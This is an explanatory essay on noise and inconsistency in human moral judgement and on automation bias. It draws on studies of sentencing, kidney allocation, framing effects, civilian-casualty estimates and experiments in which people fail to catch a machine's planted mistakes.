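Suppose three reviewers score how urgently each of two families needs a visit, on a scale from 0 to 10. A panel has discussed both cases at length and agreed on the right scores.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Carl | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Reviewers' average | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Agreed answer | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

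The reviewers' average is one point too low in both cases, so the bias is −1 and its square is 1. In each case, one score is two points below the reviewers' average, one matches it and one is two points above. The squares of these gaps average 8 ÷ 3, or 2.67, which is noise². The mean squared error is therefore 1 + 2.67 = 3.67. Comparing the scores directly with the agreed answers gives the same result. The errors are −3, −1 and 1 in case 1, and the same in a different order in case 2, so their squares average 11 ÷ 3, or 3.67.

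Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divided noise further in their book *Noise* (2021). *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies their scheme to radiotherapy, sets out the division as:

Noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from consistent differences between judges, as when one oncologist always marks out a larger area for treatment than her colleagues. In the example, Ana's average is 2 points below the overall average of 5.5, while Ben's and Carl's are each 1 point above. Level noise² is therefore (4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2. The remaining 0.67 is the square of pattern noise, which arises because people react differently to particular cases. Ben and Carl have the same average, but Ben thinks the second family needs a visit more urgently than the first, and Carl thinks the opposite.

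Some pattern noise is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness. Ben may always find the second family's case more urgent, or he may have read the file at the end of a bad day. We can't tell which from one round of scores. If he scores the same files again next month, we can estimate his occasion noise² as half the average squared difference between his old and new scores. We halve the average because both sets of scores contain noise.

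Without the agreed answers, nobody could calculate the bias or the mean squared error, but the noise² would still be 2.67. Noise is therefore especially useful for studying ethical decisions. If an agency reduces noise² without changing the reviewers' average, the mean squared error falls by the same amount, whatever the right answers are.

Organisations collect this kind of data with a noise audit. They choose realistic cases and have several people who normally do the work judge each one independently, using the same information and scale. To measure occasion noise, they present some cases again weeks later, with new names or a different layout so people are less likely to remember their first answers. In one audit described in *Noise*, an insurance company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same policy, but the median difference was 55%.

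A study of American judges came closer to measuring moral weighing. In 1981 Kevin Clancy and colleagues reported how 208 federal judges had sentenced the defendants in 16 hypothetical cases. The judges were unanimous about imposing a prison term in only three. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Differences in judges' overall severity (level noise) and disagreements about which defendants deserved harsher sentences (pattern noise) each had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. If every judge had been equally severe overall, about half the variance would have remained.

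### Asking the same people again

The judges sentenced each defendant once, so the study can't show how much of their disagreement was occasion noise. In research published in 2023, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with the characters renamed the second time. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated whether the person should do it, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". The test-retest correlation, which would be 1 if the two sets of answers matched perfectly, averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas.

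About half the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Many changed only in degree, but 14% of ratings crossed the middle of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. This share ranged from 8% for the most stable dilemma to 20% for the least stable. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they weren't usually small slips around the midpoint. Just over half the participants reversed at least one answer.

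To find out whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited them back for a third round and analysed the responses of 241 of them. A change based on reasons should usually last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Most of the changes therefore look more like wavering than learning, although people don't always know why they changed an answer, and someone who is still thinking a problem through might change it twice.

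These dilemmas are meant to be hard, so they might exaggerate how unstable moral judgement is. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared them with the items on two general questionnaires about morality and found similar stability on three measures. The instability doesn't seem limited to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five.

### How instability limits accuracy

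Unstable answers can't be very accurate. To see why, treat each answer *X* as the sum of a person's stable view *T* and occasion noise *E*. If the noise is unrelated to the stable view, equally large on both occasions, and independent from one occasion to the next, the test-retest correlation *r* is the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable views:

*r* = variance of *T* ÷ variance of *X*

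Noise of this kind has no connection with the right answers either, so a person's answers can track the right ones only through the stable view:

Correlation of *X* with the right answers = √*r* × correlation of *T* with the right answers

The last term can't be more than 1, so the correlation between someone's answers and the right ones can't be more than √*r*. When *r* is 0.66, this maximum is about 0.81. If scores and right answers both follow bell curves, a reviewer at the maximum would correctly pick the more serious of two cases about 80% of the time. A reviewer whose stable views are mistaken would do worse, and *r* doesn't measure how much worse.

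Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated the figure of 0.66 by comparing different people's answers to the same dilemma, but an agency would want to compare one reviewer's scores across many cases. If those cases ranged from trivial to appalling, the reviewer would probably rank them in much the same order each time, so *r* would be higher, though it could be lower if they were all close calls. So 0.81 illustrates how the ceiling works but isn't a measured limit on any operator.

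### Choosing between two patients

Operators often have to choose between two people's claims, as when the failing robot must block either the ramp or the fire exit. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied a choice of this type by asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, with up to ten sessions each over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs recurred, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled. They analysed answers only from people who gave at least 300, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

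In one pair from the second study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. On this pair and two other controversial ones, participants gave their own usual answer 86% to 88% of the time, compared with about 99% on three uncontroversial pairs.

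At a stability of 86%, people who faced the same hard choice twice gave the kidney to a different patient roughly one time in five. If a person picks one patient 86% of the time, the chance that two of their answers differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. The average across participants was lower, about 20%, because some always gave the same answer and others split their answers almost evenly. Even someone who decided by tossing a coin 20 times would have a stability of about 59% on average, because one side nearly always comes up more often than the other.

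If one patient in each controversial pair had the better claim, these contradictions mean that at least 12% to 14% of the answers were wrong. Disagreement between people implies a much higher minimum. Where participants split 53 to 47, at least 47% of the answers were wrong, whichever patient deserved the kidney. If the two patients had equally good claims, nobody was wrong. Boerstler and colleagues allow that some participants may have been indifferent, but point out that the patients wouldn't be. A coin toss would give two equal patients the same chance, but a choice that depends on the decision-maker's mood might not.

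Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. In the pair described above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They were least consistent when their other choices implied that they considered the two patients' claims nearly equal.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person on different days matched on 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. The method itself causes some of the mismatch, since models fitted to an imaginary participant who always followed the same policy matched on only 89%.

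A larger study had similar results. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who had judged pairs of kidney patients in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when some facts favoured one patient and some the other. About a thousand others started the study but dropped out or failed attention checks. Those who remained may have been unusually conscientious, so the true rates could be higher.

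Some of the 404 participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices can't show which. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. When the researchers trained a model on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

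This instability also affects rules based on people's answers. A large survey would average out much of the occasion noise, but a formula based on a dozen committee members' answers would keep more of it.

### Wording and order

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% preferred the certain option. Another group read about the same two options described in terms of deaths, so the certain option meant that 400 people would die. Only 22% preferred it.

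*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 109 articles on effects of this kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the wording moved the average answer by 0.50 standard deviations. But there were suspiciously few small studies with weak effects, and many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance, which suggests that researchers or journals had favoured positive findings. Adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations, which would turn a 50–50 split under one wording into roughly 59–41 under the other. That effect is much smaller than the famous example suggests, but it could still decide a close case.

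Some philosophers deny that the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" might suggest that at least 200 will survive, while "400 people will die" sounds final. People who think the descriptions state different facts aren't being inconsistent when they answer differently. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to show this for each scenario, and that wording effects still reveal unreliability wherever the descriptions are equivalent.

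Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that moral judgements are fairly reliable because different wording leaves about 80% of them unchanged. McDonald and colleagues object that she reached this figure by comparing the answers of separate groups. If 50% of one group approve of an action and 70% of another group approve when they read a different description, at least 20% of people would answer differently under the two descriptions. But the share could be as high as 80%, because people who switch from yes to no cancel out people who switch from no to yes. The comparison therefore gives only an upper limit on the share of judgements that are stable.

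Demaree-Cotton is probably still right that most judgements stay the same when the wording changes, since it would be odd for one description to push many people in opposite directions. The philosopher Joshua May similarly argues that framing changes only a minority of moral judgements, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, reply that even this would be troubling. How troubling it would be depends on the decision. If 80% of a screener's judgements stayed the same after rewording, the other 20% would still affect families, and she couldn't tell which ones.

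Whoever designs an operator's screen chooses its wording. If targeting software always reports how many residents a strike would leave unharmed, it may push every officer towards approval, which is bias. If some analysts write about survivors and others about deaths, the same sensitivity to wording makes officers' judgements vary, which is noise. An audit in which everyone sees the same screen would miss the bias.

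The order of cases can matter too. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reviews experiments in which people judged the same scenarios in different sequences. Their judgements of clear cases were stable, but their judgements of borderline ones depended on what came before. People also seemed to become stricter more readily than they became more lenient. A screener who has just read about a badly injured child might therefore judge the next family more harshly than if she had read their case first, although none of these experiments tested screeners.

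Moral philosophers are susceptible to such effects too. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested 324 of them, along with 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside academia. The order of the scenarios influenced all three groups to a similar degree. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them seem to have adjusted their principles to fit answers that the order had influenced. In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects, and philosophers who called themselves experts on the issue were just as susceptible.

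The evidence for other irrelevant influences is weaker. Experimenters have used foul smells, film clips and hypnosis to test whether disgust makes people judge others more harshly. Some reported that it does, but several attempts to repeat the findings failed, and the published results show strong signs that studies finding no effect went unpublished. Employers therefore have better reason to worry about the wording on an operator's screen than about the effects of disgust.

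### Professionals judging the same case

Research ethics committees decide whether a proposed study treats its participants acceptably. When a study needs approval from a committee at each of several hospitals, their decisions on the same proposal can be compared. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported on seeking approval for an observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed it to qualify for a quick review under federal rules. Ten sites gave it a quick review and 31 required a full one. One exempted it from review, although it didn't qualify, and one rejected it as too risky.

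Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Some of these requests were mistakes by any standard, because the committees exist to protect participants. Other differences may have had good local reasons, such as a hospital's own policies, so we can't treat all of the variation as noise. Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz had more control over what committees saw in an earlier experiment, reported in 1982. They sent three deliberately flawed proposals to committees at major American universities, of which 22 took part, and found substantial inconsistency in how the committees applied ethical, scientific and consent standards.

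A committee should be more consistent than its members, although it can't average out the mistakes they share. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) discusses two experiments that measured how far committees agree. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Each time, about half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. This was much better than chance, which would have led to the rejection of roughly three quarters of them, but the outcome for a borderline paper still depended heavily on luck. The committees were judging scientific merit, so this is only indirect evidence about ethical decisions.

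The evidence closest to an operator's work concerns civilian deaths. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports a survey of 234 American and Israeli officers, 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, and 960 members of the American public. Participants read about possible attacks on an enemy's main headquarters and on a fairly small air base, and were told to assume that no attack causing less harm would achieve the same result. Those who thought the target was legitimate then said how many civilian deaths would be acceptable, or chose an answer such as "none" or "almost any number".

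The researchers had no right answer to compare these responses with, so they looked at whether people agreed with each other, whether they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, and whether irrelevant details influenced them. The officers and academics seemed to understand the principle, since most avoided the extreme answers and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. The public did both less reliably.

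But the experts who gave a number disagreed widely about what it should be:

| Acceptable civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters: middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Air base: median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base: middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

If an attack on the headquarters would kill 150 civilians, at least half of these officers would consider that too many, while at least a quarter would consider it acceptable. The median number of deaths the officers would accept was 50 for both targets, but for the headquarters the upper quartile was nearly seven times the lower quartile. A civilian's protection would therefore depend more on which officer was on duty than on which of the two targets the army wanted to destroy, and individual assessment loses much of its point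 when that is so.

Combat experience made no real difference to the officers' answers, and neither did an academic's field. Israeli officers, however, accepted fewer civilian deaths than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. This suggests that training, military culture or national policy can shift judgements, although the study can't show which was responsible or which group was closer to being right. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, conclude that the law may protect civilians unreliably even when armies try to follow it.

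The study probably overstates how much officers would disagree about a real strike. The scenarios were brief, whereas a real commander has legal advice, limits set by superiors and much more detail about the target. "How many deaths would be acceptable?" is also harder to answer than "Would 20 be too many?", and most of these officers would have agreed on the second question. But a commander with more detail would still have to decide how to weigh a headquarters against 150 lives, which is what the officers disagreed about most.

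Professionals' decisions can also be inconsistent with their own assessments. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts rated how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders could function and decided whether to grant them disability benefits. The experts' ratings had no statistically significant relationship with how often they granted the benefits. Experts who described themselves as more intellectually humble were no more consistent. However, a small sample can miss a real relationship, and experts might have reasons for granting benefits that the ratings don't capture.

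### From volunteers to operators

Most of the evidence about professionals concerns disagreement between people, while the evidence that individuals contradict themselves comes mainly from volunteers, who had no training, no policy to follow and no responsibility for what happened next. People might judge differently when the consequences are real. This is a more serious concern than online testing, which seems to make little difference, since McDonald and colleagues found almost identical framing effects online and in person.

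People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas can be a poor guide to what they will do. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants didn't know that. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of people who only imagined the situation. The study doesn't show whether real stakes make people more consistent.

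Training should reduce level noise, because operators who learn the same policy and discuss the same examples will probably come to use a scale in similar ways. They also get feedback on facts. For example, a remote agent who misreads a set of traffic cones may soon see the car get stuck. They get much less feedback on moral weighing. No later event shows an officer that 50 deaths were too many, so years of experience may make him more confident without making him more accurate. The philosophers and the combat veterans fit this pattern, though neither study tested whether individuals gave the same answer twice.

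Participants in the second kidney study typically took six or seven seconds over a controversial pair, which is similar to the few seconds a Waymo agent spends on a request, so time pressure may differ less between them than we would expect. The kidney results are weaker evidence about a commander who has a lawyer and several hours.

An operator's measured consistency also depends on how many hard cases she sees. Suppose a person's two answers to the same case differ 20% of the time on hard cases and 1.4% of the time on easy ones, as in the second kidney study. If one case in ten is hard, the operator would contradict herself on about 3% of all cases. If half are hard, the figure rises to about 11%. Software that handles the easy cases and sends people the ambiguous ones therefore makes its operators look less consistent, even if their judgement hasn't changed. A company that compared them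 with operators who handle every case would wrongly conclude that their judgement was worse.

Nobody seems to have published a noise audit of remote-assistance agents or of officers who approve targets. Robotaxi companies could run one fairly easily because they already record the requests. If a company showed its agents 400 old requests a second time and 10% of the answers changed, it could be reasonably confident that the true rate was between 7% and 13%. It would then have to sort the changed answers by hand, because not every change is a change in moral judgement. An agent who notices a cyclist only on the second viewing has corrected a factual mistake, while one who sees the cyclist both times but gives her less room the second time has weighed her safety differently.

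## Whether people catch a machine's mistakes in experiments

An operator could pass a test of consistency by agreeing with the machine every time. If targeting software labels a school as a barracks, an officer who trusts the label will approve the strike each time. Laws that require human oversight are based on the assumption that the officer will sometimes notice the mistake. Researchers can test this assumption by planting mistakes in a machine's advice and counting how many people correct them.

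### How automation bias works

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software didn't mark. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when a child-welfare screener closes a case because of a mistakenly low risk score.

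Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated errors of omission in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that normally announced important events. When it failed to announce one, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer.

People check a machine's work less when checking seems wasted. If a machine is wrong once in 200 cases and each check takes a minute, a reviewer spends over three hours checking for every mistake she could find. She can skip nearly all of those checks without anything going wrong. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people missed significantly more of a machine's mistakes when its accuracy was consistently high than when it varied.

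A better machine can leave fewer uncaught mistakes even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes, so 2% of cases end with an uncaught mistake. If engineers cut the machine's error rate to 1% and the reviewer relaxes until she catches only 20% of its mistakes, that falls to 0.8% of cases. The decisions have improved, but the reviewer now contributes almost nothing, and an organisation that counts on her as a safeguard is mistaken.

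People can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose an officer is right 80% of the time, a machine is right 95% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, the machine is right about 83% of the time, so the officer does better by deferring, even though she then repeats all the machine's mistakes. Her reliance is excessive only if it goes beyond what the machine's accuracy and the other evidence justify. What an experiment shows about bias therefore depends heavily on how accurate the machine was and what participants knew about it.

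### Random advice about drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 Americans online. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The researchers asked them to kill enemies and spare civilians, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

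In each of 12 rounds, eight aerial photographs flashed up for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire. The robot's opinion was random and disagreed with the participant's in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. Participants didn't know this and never found out whether their answers were correct.

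| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answers about 98% of the time or more. Accuracy over all 12 rounds therefore fell about half as far as in the table, to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

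The robot's appearance made little difference. Students gave in as readily to a projection as to a life-sized robot in the room. Online, participants changed 68% of their answers when a humanoid disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Participants' confidence in their answers mattered more. In the laboratory, those who changed an answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

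The robot's advice was random, which makes these results hard to apply to real systems. It had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to analyse such images, and participants had little chance of discovering that it was useless. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a person who was right 70% of the time in about four rounds out of 12. This one disagreed in six, a difference that would be hard to notice. With the better robot, participants who changed their answer after a disagreement would have been right about 80% of the time. The experiment shows that uncertain people become less accurate when they trust a worthless adviser, but we can't use it to estimate how many mistakes they would make with a system that an army had tested properly.

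The experiments suggest that operators won't reliably discover that a system is worthless if nobody tells them how their decisions turned out. Such feedback is often missing in war. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and they didn't recruit people with relevant training. Participants also showed some caution about killing, as they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

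### Trusting too much and too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then usually suggested an answer, which could be wrong, and participants could change their own. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

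People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI system. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that beginners trust AI too little, that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this. But the most knowledgeable people changed their answers even less often than the beginners, who are said to trust AI too little. The percentages also include changes made after both right and wrong advice, so they can't show on their own whose trust was misplaced.

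A further analysis supports them better. It covered people who had done badly in practice rounds, and changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Only about half of these changes were improvements among those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. There was also a hint across the whole sample that people trusted AI too little. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, people changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI system.

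Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI system gave a wrong answer in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and civilians 18% of the time. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for well-tested advisers as for those still in testing, while civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

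Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft in practice, although the analysis adjusted for that. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure appears to include people who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right, so it probably overstates distrust of the advice considerably.

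Another experiment makes the two kinds of mistake easier to compare. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four hard questions each, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. When the researchers tested it beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

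Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. They made about 223 mistakes, around 120 on questions the model had got wrong and the rest on questions it had got right. So they trusted the model too much on some questions and too little on others, and simply telling them to be more sceptical might have made their results worse.

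Recchia and colleagues ran a second study, in which people could check a model's answers by searching online. Their confidence in the answers rose after the search even when the answers were wrong. People who expect a machine to be right may show confirmation bias, finding support for its answer more convincing than evidence against it. An officer who searches the intelligence files for signs that a building is a barracks could show the same bias.

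### When the evidence is on the screen

In the drone-strike experiments, participants could check the robot's opinion only against their memories. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave people everything they needed to find the mistakes. Each of 2,784 online workers checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The original table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included several kinds of error.

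Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules about which emissions counted to spot. Some of these misses probably reflect difficulty rather than trust in AI, but how many is unknown because the experiment had no group that read the tables without a suggestion. Either way, an organisation that relies on human checks may have reviewers who correct plenty of small slips and still miss the errors that take the most understanding to find.

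About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI rejected more correct figures than those who admired it, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Workers who saw three correct suggestions at the start did no worse afterwards than those who saw three wrong ones. This is some evidence against the idea that a reliable machine makes people careless, though three suggestions may be too few for a habit to form.

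People who dislike AI sometimes still accept its mistakes. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work in their own subject, a checklist showing which parts were right, and a score of five out of ten. The correct score was eight for some teachers and two for others. The researchers told each teacher that the score came from either an AI system or a human colleague, then asked for a final grade.

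When the original score was too harsh, teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct one if they thought the score came from AI rather than a colleague. When the score was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. The comparison measures only the effect of the label, not the full effect of seeing a wrong score, because a colleague's wrong score could have influenced teachers too.

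The teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most didn't want to use it. But those who saw a harsh AI score tended to think the system was capable, perhaps because they took severity as a sign of rigour. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, whom a school might well choose to supervise such a system. A child-welfare agency might therefore want to test whether its screeners are slower to question overly severe scores than overly lenient ones.

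### Experts doing their own kind of work

Many experiments ask people to do something they have never done before, which gives them good reason to rely on a machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers 37 studies of how people use AI tools to analyse data and make decisions. Many of the studies found automation bias, but others found little or none, and results were mixed even among studies of experts in the relevant field. Experts may plausibly be less prone to it, because they can form their own opinion to compare with the machine's. An experienced doctor, for example, can often decide on a treatment from the patient's data alone.

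The drone-strike results may therefore overstate how readily trained operators would defer to a machine. But the studies used different tools and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise. A small study can also easily miss a moderate bias. The Greek teachers were experts too, working in their own subjects with a checklist, and they still deferred more to AI when it was harsh.

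*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They made 560 of the estimates with AI support. In 67 cases, the AI advice led an expert to move an estimate across a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of the assisted estimates). Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

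The 7% figure is low compared with the drone-strike experiments, where people changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. But it is a share of all the estimates, including those where the advice was correct or confirmed the expert's view, so experts must have accepted a higher share of the misleading suggestions. They would also have been slightly more accurate relative to the threshold if they had ignored the advice in all 67 cases.

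### Recognising facts and weighing harms

Nearly all these experiments tested whether people could recognise a fact. An aircraft was friendly or hostile, a figure matched the table or didn't, and even the students' work had a correct score, although a wrong score would be unfair to the student. Participants in the drone-strike experiments decided whether to kill, but the instructions had already settled the moral question by telling them to kill enemies and spare civilians, so they only had to work out which symbol they had seen.

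In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl came closer to testing moral weighing. They asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, after showing them advice from the chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, so the researchers could show different people opposite advice. Participants' judgements tended to match the advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it.

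The experiment shows that an inconsistent adviser can make people's moral judgements less consistent, and that people may not notice its influence. Advice about moral trade-offs may also be harder to resist than advice about facts, because it is harder to check against evidence. An officer who doubts that a building is a barracks can ask for another photograph, but she can't use one to work out whether destroying the building is worth 50 civilian deaths.

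### What reduced the problem

Offering people bonuses for accuracy had no clear effect in the two experiments that tried it. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers the chance of a £0.75 bonus, and Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus. The sums were small, but people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

Making it easier to object might help more. Beck and colleagues required some workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the machine's. These workers let more errors through, presumably because accepting a figure was less work. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Whether to drop such a requirement depends on which mistake matters more. A needless delay is usually easier to put right than a wrongful death, so before a strike an officer should probably be able to object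 with one click and explain later.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite research in which similar measures reduced excessive trust in AI advice about planning healthy meals. However, their own participants had to commit to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first is likely to help only if it gives people firm grounds for their answer.

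Seeing arguments for both sides may help people catch a machine's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues showed half their participants a case for each possible answer before the participants questioned the model. These participants were more accurate than the others on questions that the model had got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. They were also more accurate overall, 73% against 69%, but that difference could easily have been chance. A targeting system could similarly show the best case that a building is civilian beside the case that it is military.

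A machine can also withhold its advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but led them to miss more cases in which something was wrong. The clinicians may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, in which case displaying "not assessed" might work better than leaving a blank space.

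The most recent experiment concerned parole, where a decision-maker must weigh a prisoner's freedom against the safety of others. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole in fictional cases based on real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart supposedly showing how biased the AI was against one racial group. The recommendations were right half the time, and the figures in the charts were randomly generated.

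The researchers counted a decision as correct if it denied parole to someone who had gone on to reoffend or granted it to someone who hadn't, so they tested people's predictions more than their moral judgement. They measured unfairness as the difference in each participant's accuracy between male and female prisoners, and between black and white prisoners.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and chart |
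|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Average accuracy gap by race, in points | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants made four times as many decisions with the charts as they did alone, and small samples can produce large gaps by chance. Someone who decides four men's cases and four women's, and gets three of the men's and two of the women's right, has a gap of 25 points without necessarily being biased. The last row of the table gives the average gap for an imaginary participant who has no bias and is right 60% of the time. That gap falls from 27 points to 14 as the number of decisions rises, much as the measured gaps did. Daish and colleagues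 say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could account for the whole improvement.

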